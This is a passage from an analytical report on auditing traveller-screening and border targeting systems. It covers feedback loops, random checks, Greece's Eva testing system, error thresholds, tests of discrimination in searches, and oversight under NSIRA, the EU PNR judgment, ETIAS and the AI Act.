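| "Evasive answers" noted after a watchlist match | The watchlist | An officer who knew of the match | Do not use it as proof of risk |
| Conviction after a foreign police investigation | A source outside the agency | A court | Use it, but ask how the foreign police chose their suspect |

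Targeting rules need the same test, since Canadian analysts build new scenarios partly from recent seizures. If officers made most of those seizures by following the old scenarios, the new scenarios may mainly repeat the old ones. An agency that does not record the reason for each check cannot run this test, and the auditor should report the missing records as a finding.

The next test compares targeted finds with those from a steady stream of random checks. Earlier, these checks served to estimate how many offenders the system misses, but here they help show whether the targeted finds match where violations occur. If officers make 5,000 random checks on each of the two routes, they should find about 50 violations on each, which would contradict the 60 to 40 split in the targeted finds. Because of chance, a gap of up to about 20 finds would not be surprising even if the routes were identical.

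Random searches are even more useful over several years. If the north's share of finds from targeted searches keeps rising while its share of finds from random searches stays the same, the targeting has probably caused the rise. If both shares rise, smugglers may really have moved north.

### Retraining the model and following cleared travellers

An auditor can also train a second version of the model without the system's own records, removing inputs such as the number of previous inspections and labels such as the refusals and suspicious notes above. If many travellers then drop out of the top 1 per cent, the original scores depended heavily on the agency's past attention to them.

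That alone does not show which version is better, because previous inspections may contain real information. The auditor should test both versions on travellers from the random stream. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, similarly notes that a real-world comparison of selection methods needs a sample that investigators chose at random. The second version may also do worse simply because it had less data. To allow for this, the auditor can train a third version after removing the same number of records at random.

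To test one person's case more quickly, the auditor can score the same journey twice in a copy of the system, with and without a particular record. If CBP did this for the Maine couple's return from Quebec, it could show whether the record of January's events changed the system's output.

Auditors can test whether the agency's corrections work by tracking travellers after a false match is cleared. Suppose officers mistake 1,000 travellers for people on a watchlist and then clear them. Over the next year, 80 of them go to secondary inspection, compared with 20 of 1,000 similar travellers who never had a match. The difference suggests that the false match is still affecting them.

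Repeated matches could also occur without a feedback loop, because a traveller who shares a name with a suspect will keep matching whether or not the first mistake was recorded. A good comparison group would be people with equally confusable names whom officers have not yet stopped. Auditors should also count later searches and delays separately from database matches.

### Greece's Eva system

Agencies can weaken a feedback loop in advance by using some checks to learn about travellers they know little about. Researchers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means checking the people who already look riskiest.

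Greece did this nationally in 2020 with Eva, a system that chose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes its use at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. A project page from its developers at the University of Pennsylvania, *Targeted COVID-19 Testing at the Greek Border*, states the problem: "today's testing decisions determine tomorrow's data".

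Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival. Eva grouped travellers by country, region, age and sex, and estimated every day how common infection was in each group. Most groups had few positive tests, so Eva combined each group's own results with the overall pattern. It then divided the available tests between groups with high estimated infection rates and groups whose rates were uncertain. Laboratories returned results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used them in its next estimates. Bastani and colleagues explain that without the tests for groups with uncertain rates, Eva would soon have had no recent data on many groups with moderate infection rates, and could have missed a sudden rise.

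In August and September, Eva processed about 41,800 forms a day and tested roughly one arriving household in six. It found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have with the same number of tests. In October, when fewer travellers arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them, the ratio fell to 1.36. In the peak season, Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as testing based on each country's published cases, deaths or positive test rates would have.

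Greece did not run these alternatives alongside Eva. The researchers estimated how the alternatives would have performed by reweighting Eva's test results, which was possible because they knew how Eva had allocated the tests. The main comparisons are with random testing and with targeting based on published statistics. They show that targeting with recent border data worked well, but not how much of the benefit came from exploration.

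The published statistics were a poor substitute for testing arrivals. When the researchers used them to separate high-risk countries from low-risk ones, four of five models did barely better than guessing. An agency that relies on outside crime figures to decide which travellers to search could have a similar problem.

### Exploration in customs inspections

Customs offices face the same choice with imported goods. *GraphFC* (2023), a study of customs fraud, describes how offices usually rank declarations by suspicion and expected revenue and inspect those at the top. Most of the fraud involves declaring goods below their real value, and offices normally have labels for only a small share of shipments.

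In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues used multi-year import records from three African countries to simulate several strategies for choosing which items to inspect. After each round of simulated inspections, they added the results to the training data and updated the model. Choosing only the most suspicious items brought in more revenue at first, but as trade patterns changed, a mixture of suspicious items and items the model was uncertain about eventually did better. The experiment replayed old records, so importers could not respond to each strategy as they might in real life.

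Exploration can be built into risk-based selection instead of relying on a fixed quota of random checks. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* finds that investigating only the most suspicious insurance claims can lead the insurer to learn the wrong signs of fraud, and proposes choosing claims with a probability proportional to their estimated risk. Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten claims, and a model puts the chance of fraud at 30 per cent for one and 5 per cent for each of the others. The usual method always picks the riskiest claim, while the proposed method picks it 40 per cent of the time and one of the other nine 60 per cent of the time.

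### Why exploration would not work for terrorism

Eva worked because it received many test results quickly. With about 7,000 households tested a day and roughly two infections per 1,000 travellers, it would have had about 14 positive results a day even if each household had only one member. Customs officers can also usually work out what a shipment is worth soon after they open it.

If one traveller in ten million were planning an attack, 7,000 exploratory checks a day would reach an attacker about once every four years, and the officer might not recognise him. If he later attacked, that would give the model only one new case to learn from, months or years after the check. Unlike a virus, a terrorist group could also study how travellers are selected and send someone from whichever group officers seemed to check least.

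## Weighing errors and who bears them

Even if an agency knew exactly how often its system was wrong, it would still have to decide how many innocent people it is willing to stop for each smuggler or attacker it catches.

### The probability at which a flag pays off

Let *p* be the probability that a traveller has the target condition, *B* the value of a true detection and *C* the cost of a false flag. Flagging the traveller has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The benefit exceeds the cost when

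*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If a false flag costs $100 and *p* is one in 10,000, *B* must be at least $999,900, because the agency would stop 9,999 innocent people, at $100 each, to find one guilty person.

The agency should use *p* for travellers just above the cutoff, not the average for everyone flagged. Suppose 1,000 flagged travellers include 50 smugglers, but only one of them is among the 500 with the lowest scores. If a find is worth $10,000 and a false flag costs $100, the threshold is about 1 per cent. Average precision is 5 per cent, which is above the threshold, but precision in the lower half is only 0.2 per cent, so the agency should stop flagging those travellers.

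The required *B* rises in proportion to *C*. If a flag only sometimes prevents the harm, *B* is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance of preventing it, so the harm must be larger to justify the same flag. CBP flagged Abdulmutallab in 2009, for example, but too late to keep his bomb off the plane. The costs in this table are invented, and *p* is one in 10,000 throughout.

| What a false flag leads to | Assumed *C* | Harm at stake, if a true flag always prevents it | Harm at stake, if it does so one time in ten |
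|---|---|---|---|
| A short interview | $100 | $1 million | $10 million |
| A missed flight | $1,000 | $10 million | $100 million |
| A wrongly refused visa | $50,000 | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Years on a watchlist | $500,000 | $5 billion | $50 billion |

An agency should not use the same risk-score cutoff for every consequence. If detecting a threat is worth $10 million, an interview that costs $100 is worthwhile when the traveller has a one in 100,000 chance of being a threat, but a visa refusal that costs $50,000 requires a chance of about one in 200.

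Critics sometimes overlook how much the consequences of a false hit vary. EDRi's *Why EU passenger surveillance fails its purpose* (2019), a guest post by the Austrian group Epicenter.works, warns that thousands of wrongly flagged passengers can face damaging investigations or refusal of entry. It also reports that Austria's passenger unit had about 490 hits a day to verify in early 2019, but that airport staff intervened in only 30 cases in the whole period, so most of the false hits probably went no further than a clerk's check. At the other extreme, the ACLU's *Racial Profiling Report Calls for Judicial Review of Border Searches* accused the US Customs Service of detaining some passengers for days or weeks without a judge's review.

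With a large enough *B*, the formula justifies almost any check. If preventing an attack is worth $10 billion and an interview always prevents it, a $100 interview breaks even when the traveller has a one in 100 million chance of being an attacker. The base rate in the report's first example is higher, at one in 10 million, so under these assumptions the agency should interview everybody. But an interview will often fail to expose an attacker, and the agency has a limited number of officers, so the cost of a search includes the value of whatever the officer would have found by searching someone else.

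The agency also doesn't bear most of *C* unless it has to compensate travellers. Suppose $80 of the $100 falls on the traveller and $20 on the agency. With *B* at $1 million, an agency that counts only its own costs will flag anyone with at least a one in 50,000 chance of being a threat, instead of one in 10,000.

### Officers' time and attention

Officers spend time on true flags as well as false ones. If each flag takes *K* dollars of their time, and *C* covers only the traveller's costs, the threshold becomes (*C* + *K*) ÷ (*B* + *C*). Adding $50 of officers' time to the original example raises the required *B* from $1 million to about $1.5 million.

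False flags may also make officers worse at spotting real threats. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people searched for a target among other items. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the searches contained one, but 30 per cent when only one search in a hundred did.

If officers behaved the same way, flagging more people could mean catching fewer smugglers. Suppose a strict cutoff flags 120 travellers, including 60 of the 100 smugglers who cross that day. Officers miss 7 per cent of the flagged smugglers and catch about 56. A loose cutoff flags 7,500 travellers, including 75 smugglers. Only 1 per cent of those flagged are smugglers, and officers miss 30 per cent of them, catching about 53. The loose cutoff flags 7,365 more innocent people and catches about three fewer smugglers.

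The low-prevalence effect is well supported. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was present, although their ability to tell targets from other items did not measurably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect occurs in TSA officers and is hard to reduce.

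The size of the effect at a border is much less certain. In most of the studies, targets appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of searches, and few studies went below 1 per cent. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. The effect was stronger when people learned after each search whether they had been right, but border officers rarely learn about the smugglers they miss. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short run of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets afterwards. Covert tests might have a similar benefit for officers, in addition to providing measurements.

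Officers may also stop taking the flags seriously. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "cry wolf phenomenon", in which operators who see many false alarms respond more slowly or less often. But some driving-simulator studies found that people heeded warnings about equally often whatever the rate of false alarms, according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*. An auditor could compare covert-test results from ports where officers handle many false flags with results from ports where they handle few.

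### Whether a low hit rate can mean success

An agency with a low hit rate can argue that its searches deter smugglers. If heavy searching cuts the share of passengers carrying drugs on a route from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, a smaller share of searches will find drugs even though the programme has worked.

Deterrence enters the formula as a benefit *D* from every search, including those that find nothing. It lowers the threshold to (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*B* + *C*). Once *D* is as large as *C*, the threshold is zero and the agency can justify searching anybody. The agency should therefore have to produce evidence for *D*. Otherwise it can defend any hit rate, by citing good targeting when the rate is high and deterrence when it is low.

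A 2001 model by Knowles and colleagues gives the argument a respectable theoretical basis. As *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) summarises it, drivers weigh the gains from carrying contraband against the risk of a search, while police weigh finds against the cost of searching. Critics object that the model requires every driver to know exactly how likely the police are to search him. This objection is stronger at a border, where the targeting rules are secret. Smugglers may notice that officers search many people from a particular flight, but a rule they don't know about cannot deter them.

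An auditor can use random checks to tell deterrence from bad targeting. If smugglers are staying away, the violation rate among randomly checked travellers should fall when the agency searches more people and rise when it searches fewer. If the targeting is poor, that rate will stay the same. The best test would assign some ports by lottery to several months of heavier searching, keeping the same number of random checks everywhere. The auditor should also check nearby ports, since smugglers may have changed routes.

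To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, such a test needs about 23,500 random checks in each group of ports, and more if the ports differ much from one another. COMPEX was large enough in principle, with about 12,000 checks a year at each big port, but no feasible number of checks would be enough for terrorism.

### Comparing hit rates between groups

An agency can have a reasonable overall error rate while one group bears most of the errors. Officers may search one group more often for good reasons that do not appear in the data, so the economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the success rates of searches instead of how often each group is searched. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers have apparently been searching that group on weaker evidence.

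Hit rates can mislead too, as Simoiu and colleagues show with a simple example. Some white drivers have a 1 per cent chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75 per cent chance, and officers can tell which is which. For black drivers, the chances are 1 and 50 per cent. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent, regardless of race. Their searches succeed 75 per cent of the time with white drivers and 50 per cent with black drivers, so comparing hit rates would wrongly suggest discrimination against black drivers.

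This problem is called infra-marginality. Discrimination in this sense means applying different search thresholds to different groups. The threshold shows in the weakest cases that officers still search, but a hit rate averages over all the cases they search. In the model by Knowles and colleagues, the problem disappears because potential carriers adjust to the risk of a search until the hit rate equals the threshold. An auditor who relies on hit rates alone therefore assumes a very strong form of deterrence.

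### The threshold test and a simpler alternative

Simoiu and colleagues proposed estimating the thresholds at which officers decide to search. Their threshold test assumes that each stopped driver's probability of carrying contraband is drawn from a bell-shaped or skewed curve that depends on the driver's race and the police department. Officers search when this probability exceeds their threshold for that race. A computer then looks for the curves and thresholds that best reproduce the observed search and hit rates across all departments.

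They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. The last column of the table uses the formula above, (1 − *t*) ÷ *t*, to convert each of their thresholds *t* into the number of fruitless searches it implies officers accept for each find.

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | Fruitless searches accepted per find, at the threshold |
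|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | About 6 |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | About 13 |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | About 16 |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | About 7 |

The hit rates for white and black drivers are close, but the estimated search thresholds differ by a factor of two. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16 against 13 per cent), which would suggest bias against white drivers. The threshold test instead indicated bias against black drivers, with estimated thresholds of 6 per cent for black drivers and 9 per cent for white drivers.

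The test's weakness is that it must estimate three unknowns for each group in each department (the average risk, its spread and the threshold) from only two observed rates. To do so, it assumes that the risk curves have a particular shape and vary between departments in a regular way. Goel, who helped to invent the test, concedes with Gaebler in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) that the results are sensitive to these assumptions and that the data alone cannot determine them.

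Their alternative is to infer discrimination only when officers search one group more often and those searches succeed less often. They prove that this conclusion is correct if one group's share of the people at each level of risk either only rises or only falls as risk increases. The combined test indicated widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in 2.8 million police stops in California. It would be inconclusive for Black drivers in Raleigh, because officers searched them more often and more successfully.

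The condition can fail when officers find it easier to tell guilty people from innocent ones in one group than in another. Simoiu and colleagues had earlier constructed such a case, in which officers search one group more often and less successfully even though they set a higher threshold for searching that group. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and policing. Nobody seems to have checked whether it holds for border searches.

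An auditor of a risk score has an easier job, because the cutoff is known and usually the same for everyone. The auditor can check whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group by comparing hit rates among travellers just above the cutoff. This avoids infra-marginality, although there may be few finds to compare.

### The US Customs search reform

The Customs Service, which searched arriving passengers before CBP existed, faced lawsuits in the late 1990s from travellers who said inspectors had singled them out because of race. GAO's *U.S. Customs Service* (2000) examined the records. About 140 million passengers arrived on international flights in fiscal years 1997 and 1998, and inspectors carried out personal searches on about 102,000 of them. Ninety-five per cent of these searches were pat-downs. Inspectors found contraband in 3 per cent of pat-downs, 23 per cent of strip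 searches and 31 per cent of X-rays.

GAO then compared US citizens in 1998 by race and sex. Each figure below is a multiple of the figure for white passengers of the same sex.

| | Likelihood of an X-ray | Likelihood that the X-ray found contraband | Likelihood of a strip search | Likelihood that the strip search found contraband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 8.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Black men | 8.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
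| Hispanic women | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Hispanic men | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Inspectors X-rayed Black women and Hispanic passengers of both sexes more often but with fewer finds, so they seem to have X-rayed these groups on weaker evidence. The strip-search results suggest that inspectors searched white men on weaker evidence than Black or Hispanic men. Comparing all "minority" passengers with white passengers would have obscured these differences.

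The figures cover only people whom inspectors had already picked for a personal search, and a third of the records lacked some of the data. The figures also omit each flight's origin, which inspectors said they considered. Customs welcomed the fact that GAO had not found discrimination, but GAO replied that it had not assessed whether there was any. Two years later, the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Trade and Passenger Processing* (2002) still stated that GAO had not found unfair or discriminatory selection.

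Customs changed its rules in 1999. Supervisors had to approve every pat-down except an immediate search for weapons, and port directors had to approve taking anyone to a medical facility. Customs replaced a list of 43 suspicious factors with six broad categories, such as inconsistent answers or an alert from a dog. It made inspectors record the race, sex and citizenship of everyone they searched, and a new team published the results weekly.

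| | Fiscal year 1999 | Fiscal year 2000 | Fiscal year 2001, first eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air passengers searched | 23,108 | 9,013 | 6,103 |
| Searches that found a violation | 5.7% | 14.0% | 17.3% (first six months) |
| Seizures of cocaine, heroin or ecstasy | 514 | 645 | 736 |
| Black travellers, as a share of searches with race recorded | 21% | 27% | 32% |

Before the reform, inspectors searched about 51,000 people a year, and in 1998, 3.5 per cent of those searched had contraband. By 2000 they were searching over 80 per cent fewer people. The figures come from Customs, and the Treasury Office of Inspector General did not verify them.

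The benefit came mostly from avoiding searches rather than finding more drugs. Media Awareness Project's *Fewer People Searched By Customs In Past Year*, a reposted press report, lists 1,164 seizures of all drugs in 1999 and 1,174 in 2000. Applying the hit rates in the table gives about 1,317 violations in 1999 and 1,262 in 2000, a drop of 55, while searches fell by 14,095. If nothing else had changed, the abandoned searches would have had a hit rate of about 0.4 per cent. Continuing them would have been worthwhile only if finding one violation justified about 250 fruitless searches.

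But seizures of hard drugs could have risen either because inspectors chose better or because smugglers noticed that inspectors were searching fewer people. Reliable random checks could have shown which, but the COMPEX checks of the time may not have been reliable. The reform is good evidence that an agency can drop most of its searches without finding fewer drugs, but weak evidence about how many drugs got through.

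The reform also did not benefit everyone equally. Between 1999 and 2000, searches of white, Latin and Asian travellers each fell by about 60 per cent, but searches of Black travellers fell by only 43 per cent. Missing data may explain some of that gap, because 2,666 records from 1999 did not include race. The Treasury Office of Inspector General concluded that Customs could not show its selection was neutral without knowing the race of all arriving passengers. Hit rates by race and airport would also have helped, because groups that use different airports will have different hit rates even if each airport treats everyone alike. In 2000, searches succeeded 52 per cent of the time in Miami and under 3 per cent of the time in San Francisco.

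### Repeated flags on the same people

Comparing groups can still miss individuals who are flagged repeatedly. Suppose a million innocent people each take ten trips in a year, and the false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per trip produces 10,000 false flags. If the flags fall at random, about 9,955 people get at least one, and 45 of them get more than one. If the system instead reacts to something permanent, such as a name, the same 1,000 people could be flagged on every trip, and the false-positive rate would still be 0.1 per cent.

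An auditor can use a repeat ratio to measure how much false flags concentrate on the same people. The ratio is the chance that someone falsely flagged on one trip is falsely flagged on the next, divided by the overall false-positive rate. If that rate is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 1 when false flags fall at random and 1,000 when the same people are flagged every time. The auditor should also publish the share of false flags that fall on people falsely flagged three or more times in a year. Both measures will understate the problem if people stop flying after a few false flags.

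A repeated flag is also harder to justify than a first one. *C* may rise, since an employer may forgive one missed meeting but not ten. *p* should fall, because officers have already investigated the same coincidence and found nothing. If five clean interviews lower *p* from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the required *B* rises from $1 million to $100 million, even if *C* stays at $100.

### Nationality and travel patterns

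The security case for using travel patterns is that smuggling is more common on some routes than others. If one passenger in 200 on one route carries drugs, compared with one in 10,000 elsewhere, officers who ignore the route will search about 50 times as many innocent people for each find. In GAO's survey, 85 per cent of Customs inspectors said they gave at least moderate weight to general information such as a high-risk flight or country. Supporters can make the same argument for nationality where it predicts risk.

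The argument against using a passenger's route in the risk score is that 199 of the 200 passengers are innocent, and those who fly the route to see their families will face the same suspicion every time. Using nationality is worse in this respect because travellers can seldom change it. The higher risk may also partly reflect past decisions, as critics of the UK's visa streaming tool argued.

*Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023), a legal analysis, explains that the EU's passenger data directive forbids criteria based on race, ethnic origin, religion and other listed grounds. The list does not include nationality as such. A neutral-looking criterion, such as flying from a particular country, can still be indirect discrimination if it selects people of one background disproportionately and without justification. The article criticises the EU Court of Justice for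 demanding safeguards in 2022 without explaining how authorities should implement them.

The threshold test would not settle this dispute. It detects officers who demand less evidence against one group, but not a system that treats group membership as evidence and then applies the same threshold to everyone.

An auditor can at least measure the effect of using nationality by running the score with and without it on randomly checked travellers. Suppose that, per 1,000 searches, the version with nationality finds 20 smugglers, and 600 of the 980 innocent people searched come from one country. The version without it finds 18, and 250 of the 982 innocent people searched come from that country. Removing nationality misses two more smugglers and barely changes the number of innocent people searched, but it shifts about 350 of those searches to other travellers. The threshold formula counts only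 the two missed smugglers, because it adds up errors without regard to who bears them. Legislators should decide whether a fairer spread is worth missing two smugglers, and they can do so only if the agency publishes both sets of results.

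## Giving auditors access to secret systems

To test a score with and without nationality, an auditor needs the model, the travellers' records and the results of random checks. Agencies seldom give these to outsiders. The auditor usually needs a security clearance, a legal right to the files and permission to publish at least part of the result, but few overseers have all three.

### What overseers can see, publish and compel

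| Overseer | What it can see | What the public gets | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO (United States) | Most agency records, including classified ones | A public version of each audit, with sensitive details kept for a restricted one | It can sue for records, except some on foreign intelligence. Agencies can ignore its recommendations |
| DHS Inspector General (United States) | The department's own records | Reports, some with redactions | It can subpoena documents from outside the government. The Secretary can block some counterterrorism audits but must give Congress the reasons |
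| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (United States) | Counterterrorism records across the executive branch | Unclassified reports | Agencies can ignore its recommendations |
| NSIRA (Canada) | Anything a federal department holds, except Cabinet confidences | Reports with redactions | Departments must supply documents and explanations but can ignore its recommendations |
| Supervisory Body for Police Information (Belgium) | Data held by the police and the national passenger information unit | Public versions of inspection reports | It can order corrections |
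| Other EU data protection authorities | Passenger data, targeting criteria and the databases used for matching | Varies by country | National law must give them effective powers, which can include banning a use of data |

NSIRA has an unusually strong right of access. Under the Government of Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (2019), it can read even privileged legal advice. It also decides which information is relevant to a review, so a department cannot withhold a file by calling it irrelevant.

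A legal right of access is of little use without people to exercise it. The US oversight board has had one member since 2025 and needs three for a quorum. GAO has the staff, but the agency it audits usually helps decide which details are too sensitive to publish.

Auditors' access also tends to stop at the national border. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by a judge at the EU Court of Justice, describes two Algerians married to Spanish citizens. Spain refused them a visa or entry only because Germany had placed alerts about them in the Schengen Information System, without giving reasons. The Court ruled in 2006 that Spain should have checked whether the two posed a genuine threat, and that Germany should have supplied the information to do so. An auditor with full access to Spanish files would have found the alerts but no information for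 checking them.

### NSIRA's test of Canadian targeting rules

NSIRA's review of air passenger targeting is the best public example of outsiders testing individual targeting rules. It covers November 2020 to September 2021, but its findings became public only in November 2023, when paNOW's *Spy watchdog calls for more information on border agency’s air traveller targeting* (2023) reported them.

The reviewers asked CBSA for programme documents, legal opinions, written answers, briefings and past results. They read the template for every scenario (CBSA's term for a targeting rule) that was active on 26 May 2021, and asked for the supporting documents for 12 of them. They also watched a live demonstration at the targeting centre and compared what officials had told them with copies of the programme's files.

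For each of the 12 scenarios, NSIRA asked whether the evidence was objective, credible and recent, and whether it connected each indicator to the suspected offence. It also asked whether the indicators came from enough cases and had helped find offenders before. Eleven scenarios lacked adequate justification.

| Problem in the supporting documents | Scenarios, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| They did not mention at least one of the indicators | 11 |
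| They did not show whether the indicators came from a representative number of passengers | 11 |
| CBSA could not find one or more of the documents cited | 9 |
| They relied on information more than five years old | 4 |
| They did not connect the indicators with any confirmed offence | 4 |
| It was unclear how they related to the suspected offence | 3 |

One scenario cited an op-ed containing speculative claims. The only scenario with adequate justification was based on a large number of confirmed offences. NSIRA does not explain how it chose the 12 scenarios. If it chose them at random from a long list, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share without adequate justification runs from about 62 to nearly 100 per cent, so even this small sample would be evidence of a widespread problem.

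In its reply to NSIRA, CBSA agreed with all five recommendations but said it was satisfied that justification for its targeting existed, and saw the problem as one of documentation. CBSA could be right about some scenarios, because NSIRA accepts that staff had a large body of intelligence to draw on.

The results make the reply less convincing. Three of the 12 scenarios led to no enforcement action or useful intelligence over two years. In many of the others, under 5 per cent of matching passengers led to either. Officers often found something other than what the scenario was designed to detect. Across the whole programme, 15 per cent of the passengers whom officers assessed in depth became targets in 2019–20, and about a quarter of targets produced a result, so roughly 4 per cent of in-depth assessments led to a result.

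CBSA did not track the results of random referrals, so there is no baseline for judging whether 4 per cent is good. NSIRA recommended collecting data on a comparison group. CBSA agreed, but its reply describes work on demographic data and new metrics and does not mention random referrals.

The reviewers also checked whether CBSA was using booking data for a permitted purpose. Canadian regulations restrict its use to finding people involved in terrorism or serious transnational crime. In at least 28 scenarios, the template contained no explanation of why the suspected offence was serious enough. Reviewers could identify a qualifying offence for only 29 of the 59 targets that began with an officer reading a passenger list. Although NSIRA had the right to see every document, its reviewers could not test the officers' original choices, because officers had not consistently recorded why they picked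 someone.

The redaction of the number of active scenarios is odd, because the finding about "at least 28" of them gives away a minimum.

Public reviews of secret systems can still be blunt. Fraser Valley Today's *Ottawa kept people on Canada’s no-fly list without ‘necessary grounds’* (2026) reports that a later NSIRA review found the government had kept some people on the no-fly list without proper justification.

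### The EU Court's conditions

The main European limits on targeting rules come from the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a judgment by the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) in a case from Belgium. The Court upheld the passenger data directive but interpreted it strictly. Several of its conditions are things an auditor can check:

- Passenger information units may match travellers only against databases of wanted people and objects. They may not trawl through intelligence files.
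- Units must set their criteria in advance and aim them at people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime. The criteria must take account of facts in a traveller's favour as well as facts against, and must not discriminate even indirectly.
- Staff must review every match individually, using objective written standards, and drop it if they find no grounds for reasonable suspicion.
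- Units must keep records of all this processing, including the human review.
- Each unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national supervisory authority may audit them.

The Court also ruled that authorities need not show a traveller the criteria at first, but the traveller must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and all the evidence. The traveller must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

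Many national laws still need updating, and the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) urges legislators to amend them as soon as possible. The board adds that an officer's purely subjective expectation cannot justify using the data, and that the facts behind a targeting rule must be capable of supporting reasonable suspicion. That test is hard to meet for a rule meant to find people whom nobody suspects yet. Neither the Court nor the board says what percentage of the people who match a rule must turn out to have done something wrong before it is reasonable to suspect all of them, so it is unclear whether 4 per cent, for example, would be enough. An auditor can at least supply the actual percentage for a rule, which a judge can then consider.

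### Whether the judgment bans machine learning

The Court ruled that "pre-determined" criteria exclude self-learning systems that can change the assessment, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had matched someone. That could prevent human reviewers from doing their job and deprive travellers of their right to an effective remedy.

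Lawyers disagree about how far the Court's wording restricts machine learning. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls it "a de facto ban on machine-learning algorithms". Janneke Gerards, in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), finds the wording ambiguous and thinks it allows such algorithms under very strict conditions. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* says it limits the use of self-learning algorithms to develop criteria. Biltgen repeated the Court's wording in his speech without settling the disagreement.

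The table applies two competing readings of the Court's ruling to specific systems. The narrow reading is that the Court barred only systems that change themselves without review or that nobody can explain, while the broad reading is that it barred every trained model.

| System | Does it change itself in use? | Can a reviewer explain a match? | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
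| A rule that analysts write after studying a model's output | No | Yes | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A short decision tree, trained once and then frozen | No | Usually | Allowed | Barred |
| A large neural network, trained once and then frozen | No | Often not | Doubtful | Barred |
| A model that updates itself after every flight | Yes | Often not | Barred | Barred |

The narrow reading fits the Court's words better, since a frozen model does not modify anything. The third row is the hard case because a frozen neural network falls outside the definition of a self-learning system, but the Court's concern about opacity still fully applies to it. Having an official approve each update would satisfy the phrase "human intervention or review", but would achieve little if the update consisted of a million new weights that nobody can interpret.

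Gerards also doubts that replacing algorithms with people would help much, because people think in stereotypes too and their profiling is not obviously more transparent. She puts more faith in the Court's procedural demands, such as objective review standards and good records. The Canadian evidence supports her, as NSIRA found officers' own selections harder to verify than the automated scenarios.

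### ETIAS and its screening rules

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will apply targeting rules to travellers who don't need a visa. They will fill in an online form and pay €20 for permission to visit 30 European countries. Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* reports that the European Commission has postponed the launch from the last quarter of 2026 and has not set a new date.

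Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, a central unit at Frontex, the EU border agency, will write the screening rules. These can combine an applicant's age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. An application that matches a rule will go to a national official, who must assess it individually and may not refuse it automatically because of the match.

Two boards will advise on the rules, but neither can veto them. The Screening Board consists of the national units, Frontex and Europol, which all have an operational interest in the system. The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board includes EU data protection and human rights bodies and will publish an annual report.

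The rules will draw partly on statistics about refusals of entry and overstays. Refusals can create the feedback loop described earlier for British visas, but overstaying is unusually easy to audit. The EU's Entry/Exit System records when visitors arrive and leave, so it can show who overstayed whether or not a rule flagged them. For the first few months, ETIAS could run its migration rules but hide the matches from the officials deciding applications. An auditor could then compare overstays among matched and unmatched visitors. This would not work for the security rules, because there would be far too few cases.

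### The AI Act and the US rules

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if border authorities use it to assess whether a traveller poses a security, irregular migration or health risk. Developers must test such systems for accuracy and build in logging and human oversight. Authorities must keep the logs for at least six months and assess the effects on fundamental rights. They must also register the system, but in a non-public part of the EU database. If a border authority builds its own system, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it.

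The act has large gaps for an auditor of traveller screening:

- It exempts systems used exclusively for national security.
- It does not count a rule as AI if people wrote the whole rule themselves. The 2022 judgment pushes passenger information units towards exactly such rules, so the safer an agency plays it under the judgment, the less the AI Act applies.
- The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.
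- AI components of the EU's large border databases, including ETIAS, have until the end of 2030 if they enter service before August 2027.

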